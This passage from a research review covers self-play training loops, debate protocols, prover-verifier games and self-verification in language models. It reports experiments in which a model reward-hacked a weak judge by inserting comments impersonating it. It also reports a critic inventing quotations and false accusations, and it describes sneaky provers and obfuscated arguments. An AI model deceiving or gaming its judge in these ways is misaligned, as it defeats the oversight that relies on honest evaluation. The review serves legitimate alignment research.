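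The proposer made the questions harder over time. The first-round solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's, although some of this drop may come from ambiguous questions or GPT-4o's mistakes.

Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the larger model's score was still rising slightly when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse.

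R-Zero can still be useful preparation for training on human labels. Training on human labels alone raised the four-billion-parameter model's score to 49.0, about the same as R-Zero alone. Training on the labels after two rounds of R-Zero raised it to 51.3, but after three rounds only to 49.6.

### Which problems enter training

Absolute Zero uses Python both to keep bad problems out of training and to score answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two uses separately in *Survive or Collapse*. A proposed program must pass a *gate* to enter training, which requires it to run and produce the same output twice, unless the gate is turned off and anything readable gets in. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or only on how many of its 16 answers agree. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, judged against either the true output or the output the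 proposer claims.

The experiment used a Python task, predicting a program's output, and a toy language of 15 operations in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. Accuracy started at about 14% on Python and 53% on the toy language.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
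| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Its own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, a solver trained without feedback on whether its answers were right did almost as well as one trained with it. Without that feedback, training used Python only to check that each problem had a definite answer. This fits the sharpening account, though some of the rise from 14% may come from the raw model learning the answer format.

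Without the gate, rewarding agreement led the solver to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct. Agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, so bad problems earned higher rewards than good ones. Accurate rewards did not help on Python either, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on things like the arbitrary order of items in a set.

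Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. Their results in a toy language limit that claim. A solver rewarded for true answers stayed near its starting accuracy in that language even without a gate, because the language itself rules out ambiguous problems. A stable loop therefore seems to need problems with definite answers, which either a filter or the task itself can provide. The experiments used one model with four billion parameters, and its improvements of 7 to 10 points on 150 test problems are modest evidence that it learned much in the toy language.

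They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver learned from agreement and the gate was off, accuracy on Python collapsed *faster* if the proposer had access to true outputs. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner problems, on which the solver settles into agreement more quickly. On the toy language, however, the model with the better-informed proposer ended higher (38% versus 18%), so the effect may not be general.

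When the gate admitted 5% of invalid programs, test accuracy hardly changed, but the difference between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65% when the gate admitted 20% of invalid programs, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%, even though the gate accepted every valid program and its Youden's $J$ was 0.6. In the 40% case, the model's average score on a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

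### When the proposer runs out of ideas

Even with a perfect gate, the supply of problems was limited. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, new problems drove fast progress for about 160 steps. Reusing stored problems then brought slower gains until about step 440, when progress stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for the training set. Relaxing the gate did not help, because the proposer produced too few valid problems at the right difficulty for the solver.

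Liu and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a model's own data still has anything to teach it. They use *epiplexity*, the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed for what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In practice, they train a model on the data and add up

$$\sum_i \Big(\text{loss on token } i \text{ when first seen} \;-\; \text{loss on token } i \text{ after training}\Big).$$

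Trivial problems score low because the model predicts them well from the start. Random text also scores low, because its loss never falls unless the model memorises it. Data score high when they are hard to predict at first and become predictable with training.

Using the same three kinds of task as Absolute Zero, Liu and colleagues found that stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information, and that induction tasks contained far more of it than the other two kinds. During repeated self-play, however, the amount of learnable information fluctuated without rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems narrowed to fewer patterns. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that data can be learnable without being useful for the task.

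Existing safeguards against narrowing help, but only partly. Without its penalty for repetition, R-Zero's maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty only compares wording within a batch, so it can miss a question that returns in a later batch or in different words. Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its past tasks and prompts it to write different ones. Without this, the 7B model's maths score dropped from 38.4 to 33.1.

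Other methods bring in material from outside. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the proposer sees up to five example problems at a time. SPICE, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) summarises, writes questions and reference answers from documents. Liu and colleagues argue that the model should look for new sources itself, guided by its failures, because a fixed collection eventually becomes routine too. These proposals support the sceptical view that a loop needs outside information, but the information they add is more often about what to ask than about which answer is right.

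### What carries over from games

Matching difficulty to the learner carries over best, but it takes more work outside games. A copy of a Go player is automatically a suitable opponent, whereas a proposer needs a reward that tracks the solver's ability. The proposer can also easily win unfairly by writing a question with no right answer, which isn't possible in Go because the rules always determine a winner.

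Like AlphaZero, R-Zero also trains a model to match a better version of itself. AlphaZero gets that better version from search, and R-Zero gets it from a vote over ten of the model's answers. The vote is often more accurate than a single answer, and training teaches the model to reach the same result in one attempt. But the results of real games keep correcting the estimates behind AlphaZero's search, while nothing corrects R-Zero's vote, so an error that most samples share becomes the next training target.

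Games also have no gap between practice and the real task. When AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself, it was practicing the same game it was meant to master. A language model that invents its own problems may get better at problems nobody needs solved. Absolute Zero practiced on code and improved at mathematics, which is encouraging, but mathematics, like code, has definite answers.

When no rules decide the winner, a model can still train against an opponent, but something else has to judge the outputs. Human responses can serve as the standard, but they also limit how good the model can get, as in SPIN. A program can judge the outputs if the task is executable. A vote among the model's own answers works for a few rounds if the questions have definite answers that the model often gets right. Huang, Yu and colleagues say that R-Zero, which relies on such a vote, remains hard to apply to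 creative writing and dialogue. If the solver writes ten short stories about a lighthouse and no two match, a vote can't pick a winner. A judge could choose between them, as in debate, but the model would then be learning to satisfy the judge.

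## The case for debate between models

When no program or answer key can score an answer, a judge must score it, and a judge weaker than the model will miss some errors. *Debate* is meant to make the judge's task easier by having two models argue about the answer, so that the judge only has to decide which one won.

*AI safety via debate* proposed a version in which two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. Their arguments are the candidate outputs. The judge's verdict is the score, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Training usually leaves the judge unchanged, and afterwards a developer can ask the trained model for an answer without running a debate.

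The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The game of Go illustrates why this might be true. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that reply, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score.

### Finding one false step

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about how many primes lie below 1,024. The right answer is 172, but Alice says 173. A full justification would mark every number as prime or not, which is too much for the judge to read.

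Alice instead has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and says 97 below 512 and 76 above. Bob points to the upper half, which actually contains 75. Alice splits her 76 into 38 and 38, and Bob points to the top quarter of the range, which contains 37. After ten splits a single number remains, say 1,001, and Alice has committed to the claim that it is prime. The judge checks that 1,001 = 7 × 143, and Alice loses. The judge has done ten additions and one division, and a count up to a trillion would need only about 40 splits. If Alice had given the true count at every stage, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

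### Debate and PSPACE

Complexity theory gives a measure of how much this can achieve. Let $H$ be a judge limited to polynomial time, the speed limit that defines P. It can settle only the problems in P by itself, but if a model supplies a solution $x$ to a question $q$ for it to check, the two can settle the problems in NP. Adding an opponent who may reply with any $y$ gives

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ H(q,x,y),$$

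which means that Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

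The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes mistakes. *AI safety via debate* presents the result as an analogy, since no trained model will meet those conditions.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of the range was wrong. A debater with limited computing power may not know this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but finding it would mean factoring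 the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. If Bob guesses a range each round and Alice splits it into ten again, his chance of reaching the false step after five rounds is one in 100,000.

In the *obfuscated arguments* problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into pieces too hard for either side to solve. The problem arose in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

One solution is *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, checking a computation with $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory takes the debaters on the order of $T\log T$ time. The number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the computation is. The debaters must be able to predict how a person would judge each step,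 and the honest one must be able to write out a complete argument that a careful person could check, including the steps that no one will question.

### Betting on the subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate*, from the 2025 paper, avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and defends that subclaim in the next round. Each round compares Bob's latest estimates with the earlier ones, and the last compares them with a human judgement. Alice's reward is larger when Bob's error is larger, but only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

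In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. Alice can't locate the factor either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. After another split into ten, it is probably off by only one point, so Alice has little to gain from a tangled argument.

However, Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\,\varepsilon$.

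Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. If the conclusion instead depends on all 99 steps of a proof being right, $\rho$ is 99. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The current version corrects this.

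Even with a stable argument, the incentives can be weak. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1. The computation Bob needs also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in games of this type and found that they exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. The rules reward honesty at equilibrium, but gradient-based training may not reach that equilibrium.

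*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. If Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, Bob says so and wins. For example, if she argues that most of 99 studies support the drug but counts only 50, she loses at once, because one bad study would overturn her majority. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice counts 66 supporting studies and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false, so Bob picks a false one at least a quarter of the time.

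With five levels of splitting, each debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $1/4^5$, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,100 debates then give a 95% chance of catching it, while checking the whole tree would mean judging 9.5 billion small claims. Li and colleagues also prove a matching limit. If Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, they need on the order of $\rho^d$ questions under any protocol. When an argument fails if any one step fails, $\rho = q$, so debate has no advantage over checking everything.

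| Protocol | Debaters | Judge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power and perfect play | Polynomial time, no errors | Right answer to any problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient | Honest side can write the full argument in polynomial time | Constant number of human judgements, which may be noisy | Honest side wins, even against unlimited computing power |
| Prover-estimator | Prover can answer its own subclaims; estimator has somewhat more computing power | Correct on the final small claim | Honesty pays on average over questions, if a stable argument exists |
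| Li and colleagues | Prover can answer its own subclaims; opponent needs to understand only the argument's structure | Correct on the final small claim | Honesty is the best strategy on every question, if a stable argument exists |

All four guarantees define truth by what people would conclude about small enough pieces. They don't cover biases that people keep even when the pieces are small, or establish whether a real argument has a stable form.

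### Does debate make judges more accurate?

In the first experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. *AI safety via debate* stresses that debate works only when the evidence debaters reveal can't be a lie.

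The best-known results from 2024 had a similar advantage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had debaters argue over a question about a story that the judge could not read. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and debaters selected for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. But the debaters could quote the story, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read it too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic in 2024 and found smaller gains. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, because these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

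Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play on questions about hidden stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants brought no such gain. Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the judge in an earlier comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so the new comparison used a better-calibrated judge.

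Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. The judge could see the whole problem, a programming task or a visual puzzle, and no model had to defend an assigned position. One model proposed a solution, and a critic (another instance of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 over consultancy |
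|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including in the two pairings where debate did not help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge then checked the critic's points. With gpt-oss, the judge worked through the solution for itself in 67–82% of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% after receiving a critique. It tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. In the successful pairings, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique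 gave almost all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule, but it is easy to test before training.

People can benefit from debate even where models don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy did not improve it. By design, many of the people recruited started with a false belief, which explains the low starting accuracy. Making everyone guess at random would have raised it to 50%, so the judges ended less than eight points above chance. Among model judges without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was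 not statistically significant.

### Does it make the debaters better?

A more accurate judge is useful, but a generate-and-score loop is supposed to improve the generator. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate does this on competition-style mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. In one condition, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the same model that wrote the solution also played a critic who argued that it was wrong. For example, if six of eight judge votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither condition used the answer key in training.

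| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, though the gain was only about two points. It also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas without a critic, accuracy fell after peaking while the reward kept rising. The model trained without a critic had begun to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. On tasks without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training, so keeping accuracy stable matters more than the extra two points.

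The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's responses. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

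They describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, yet the accuracy of the solutions rose. Both can happen because reinforcement learning that compares solutions to the same problem depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose that a right solution would get 90% of the judge's votes and a wrong one 50%, and that spurious objections take 40 percentage points off both. The judge now rejects far more good work, but the right solution still scores 40 points higher than the wrong one. Spurious objections harm training when they work better against right solutions than against wrong ones.

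It is less clear that the critic has to improve along with its opponent. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a frozen critic worked no better than using none. But they report that Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of many samples, found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic added little.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

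*Prover-verifier games*, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train the generator to make its work easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues, applied the idea to school mathematics. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each new verifier trains on the sneaky solutions and learns to resist them, whereas the judge in most debate experiments is frozen. An answer key determines which solutions are right, so the training still depends on information from outside the models.

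Kirchner and colleagues found a tension between accuracy and legibility, now known as the *legibility tax*. To see how it can arise, suppose a model solves 80% of problems in a terse style, and the verifier accepts 60% of those solutions. In a more explicit style, the model solves only 70%, but the verifier accepts 90% of those solutions. The model is then rewarded on 48% of problems with the terse style and 63% with the explicit style, so training favours the explicit style even though it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

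*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between a fixed solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which learns to rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it. The solutions became more legible in qualitative comparisons, and the system's accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves systematic tests with human readers to future work. It also suggests that part of the original loss of accuracy may have occurred because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

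### Persuasion and truth

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward a model for convincing a judge, whether or not it is right. If false arguments can be as convincing as true ones, more training will make the model better at deceiving the judge.

Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage in debate. In both 2024 experiments with hidden stories, more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also prompted the model to give wrong answers and then trained it as usual. The model stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency from earlier training.

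Other results from the same experiments are less encouraging. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was trained with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing its opponent of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the opponent reply restored much of the lost accuracy, but the replies became more emphatic and accusatory.

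Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 trials, or 62%. This shows that biased arguments can sway judges, but it is not an error rate, because a biased argument can still support a true conclusion. Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence. Carro and colleagues also found that when similar judges discussed a debate as a panel, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern was reversed in diverse panels.

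The evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people is also weaker than it first appeared. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, re-examined one of their settings under more realistic conditions. The reward hacking disappeared, and training raised accuracy above 70%.

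Debate seems to favour the honest side most when a debater can point to short, decisive evidence that the judge can check and the opponent can't fake, such as a pixel, a quotation or a line of arithmetic. Bluffing works when the judge can't or won't check. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate failed where judges summarised the critic instead of testing its claims. Most of the favourable results come from mathematics, code, puzzles and questions about a text, where such evidence usually exists. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones in subjective domains, and they have not yet tested debate training there.

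## On which tasks models judge their own answers well enough

In a closed loop, no opponent, program or answer key exposes mistakes, so training helps only if the model can, to some degree, tell its better answers from its worse ones. In 2024, Song and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of which tasks allow this. They sampled 128 responses to each prompt, had the same model score each response once, and measured the generation-verification gap. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Almost all were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

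They compared three ways of asking a model for a verdict. In the quickest, the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the second, the model writes a short justification and then gives a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from 1 to 10. In the third, a tournament, the model compares responses in pairs and the winners advance.

The choice of verification method mattered on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When Qwen-1.5 14B kept the fifth of its responses that one-word verdicts rated highest, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Filtering with a justification and a yes-or-no verdict raised it by 1.8 points. One-word verdicts gave the larger gain for some other models but were less dependable. The methods also made partly different mistakes. For Qwen-2 72B, filtering by one-word verdicts, yes-or-no verdicts or grades alone gained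 at most 2.5 points, while keeping only responses that passed all three filters gained 3.7.

### Larger models and the relative gap

Most gaps on GSM8K were small. The table shows results for the Qwen-2 models when they kept the responses they had graded 8 or higher. The last column gives the gain relative to the room left for improvement.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
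| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

With grades of this kind, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend, so part of the rise in the relative gap is arithmetic, because a gain of two points is a larger share of the errors when fewer errors remain. The trend was also absent in two of the three families of instruction-trained models that Song and colleagues checked, and the third family had only three models.

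To separate the two roles, the researchers had models check one another's answers. With the other model held fixed, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. They attribute the narrowing to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect, but the gap would narrow even if the errors were just as easy to detect. For example, if a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 24 points for a generator that is right 40% of the time, but by only 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

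This also helps explain why the absolute gap has no clear trend when models check themselves. A larger model is a better verifier, which widens the gap, but also a better generator, which narrows it. Using a small model to check a large one saves computation, but the gap in that setup was not always positive.

### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small Sudoku puzzles with 4-by-4 grids, and only some models with at least 70 billion parameters gained a percentage point or more in accuracy by checking their own solutions. Sudoku should be an ideal case for self-checking, because large puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check. Qwen-2 72B was right 8.8% of the time, while the solutions it accepted were right 25.8% of the time. For Llama-3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 7.2%. Llama-3 70B lost accuracy, and practically every solution that Llama-2 70B accepted was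 wrong.

A computer program can easily check a Sudoku grid, but a language model has to confirm in words that each of four rows, four columns and four squares contains no repeats, and that the original numbers are still in place. A model that misjudges one of these groups in twenty will wrongly reject almost half of all correct grids. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many checks of mathematics but few of Sudoku, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The sample check in their appendix also misreads two rows of its grid. If the models were given the same text, it may have made them worse at checking.

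Self-checking barely improved answers to trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of 3,610 factual questions correctly, and filtering its answers with its own verdicts added at most 0.3 percentage points. No model gained a full point, and some lost one or two. Song and colleagues had expected this because trivia depends on recall rather than reasoning. A model that never learned who wrote a song has no more information when it checks a name than when it produces one. However, they tried only one-word verdicts on this task.

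### When models recognise facts they can't recall

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) revises the earlier finding on trivia. The researchers taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari", using only plain statements of each fact. They then asked the models to supply the answer and, separately, to judge a right answer and a wrong one.

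Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. With more training, recall usually caught up. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. A model can therefore be better at recognising than recalling facts it has half learned or partly forgotten.

They found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock-market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recall and recognise the best-known facts, and could do neither for the most obscure. They recognised facts between these extremes more reliably than they recalled them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it were equally good at judging its own varied guesses about a game, keeping only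 the guesses it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models they tested had seen the facts often enough to recall them as well as they could check them. This can't be the whole explanation, since even the best of those models got most of the questions wrong. The two studies also measured different things. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. A model may find its own mistakes much harder to reject because it already found them plausible.

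Another test by Davidson and colleagues supports this. They asked models whether a song held a given position in the music charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The researchers did not test whether selecting among a model's own answers improves factual accuracy, so the practical value of this gap is unknown.

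Letting models think longer barely improved recall on the questions about stock prices, basketball and lotteries. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 still recalled 45% of answers on average. It accepted more of the right answers (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (61%, down from 64%). Recognition can also lag behind recall. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the open models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

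### Self-correction without feedback

A model can review and revise a single answer instead of choosing among many. *Intrinsic self-correction* means doing this without tools, hints or outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning this way. The difficulty seemed to be finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could fix an error once they knew where it was.

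Some earlier successes had relied on an answer key to decide when the model should try again, which makes self-correction look far better than it is. Suppose a model gets half of a set of four-option questions right. If it reconsiders only its wrong answers and guesses among the other three options, its score rises to 67% even if it can't detect errors.

Chen and colleagues found that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare, and that almost all new systems base their criticism on external checks, such as running the code or looking up a source. They also describe a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

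More recent models can correct themselves on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and early 2026 in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The other tasks in the table are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

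| Model | Task | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | HLE | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

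The last column shows whether a model was checking its answers. On SAT, Mistral Large abandoned only about 6% of its right answers, which suggests it could tell right answers from wrong ones. On HLE, DeepSeek abandoned almost two-thirds of its right answers. Its score still rose, but the revision looks more like a second attempt than a successful check.

A second attempt also takes extra computation, which could instead be used to sample several answers and take a majority vote. The 2023 paper recommended comparing the two methods, but Stav and colleagues did not, so their results don't show that self-correction is the best use of the computation.

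The Gemini Pro models, the strongest in the study, gained the least. Gemini 3 Pro had little room to improve on SAT. Gemini 2.5 Pro had plenty of room on HLE, but its fixes barely outnumbered its new mistakes. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer, which would leave fewer mistakes to fix in a separate review.

When a task has no clear right answer, asking a model to review its answer can prompt needless changes. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to review its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the first one in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but the gain was statistically significant for only two.

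### Judging research

Research proposals are harder to check, because nobody knows whether an idea will work until someone tries it. Researchers can instead compare a model's scores with experts' scores, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) did for 50 proposals. Two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the best three model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

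The paper calls these levels comparable, but an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert, and so easier to match. If a third expert agreed with each of the others as well as they agreed with each other, the third expert's correlation with their average would be about 0.63, so the models were probably slightly worse than another expert. Experts may also prefer ideas that turn out to fail. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), ideas from language models often don't lead to real improvements, and few verifiers reward actual performance over plausibility.

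Model judges can also be too generous. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models tended to avoid calling any idea "not novel", though their ratings were usually close to human ratings. In a loop that rewards novelty, a judge like this would give weak ideas nearly the same score as strong ones.

The way a model is asked for a judgement also matters. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Those answers usually made the questions sound partly studied. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they reported. When Zyskind built each answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, Astra's share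 of clear answers rose to 95%. A model that gives a poor assessment in its ordinary output may therefore still be able to make a better one.

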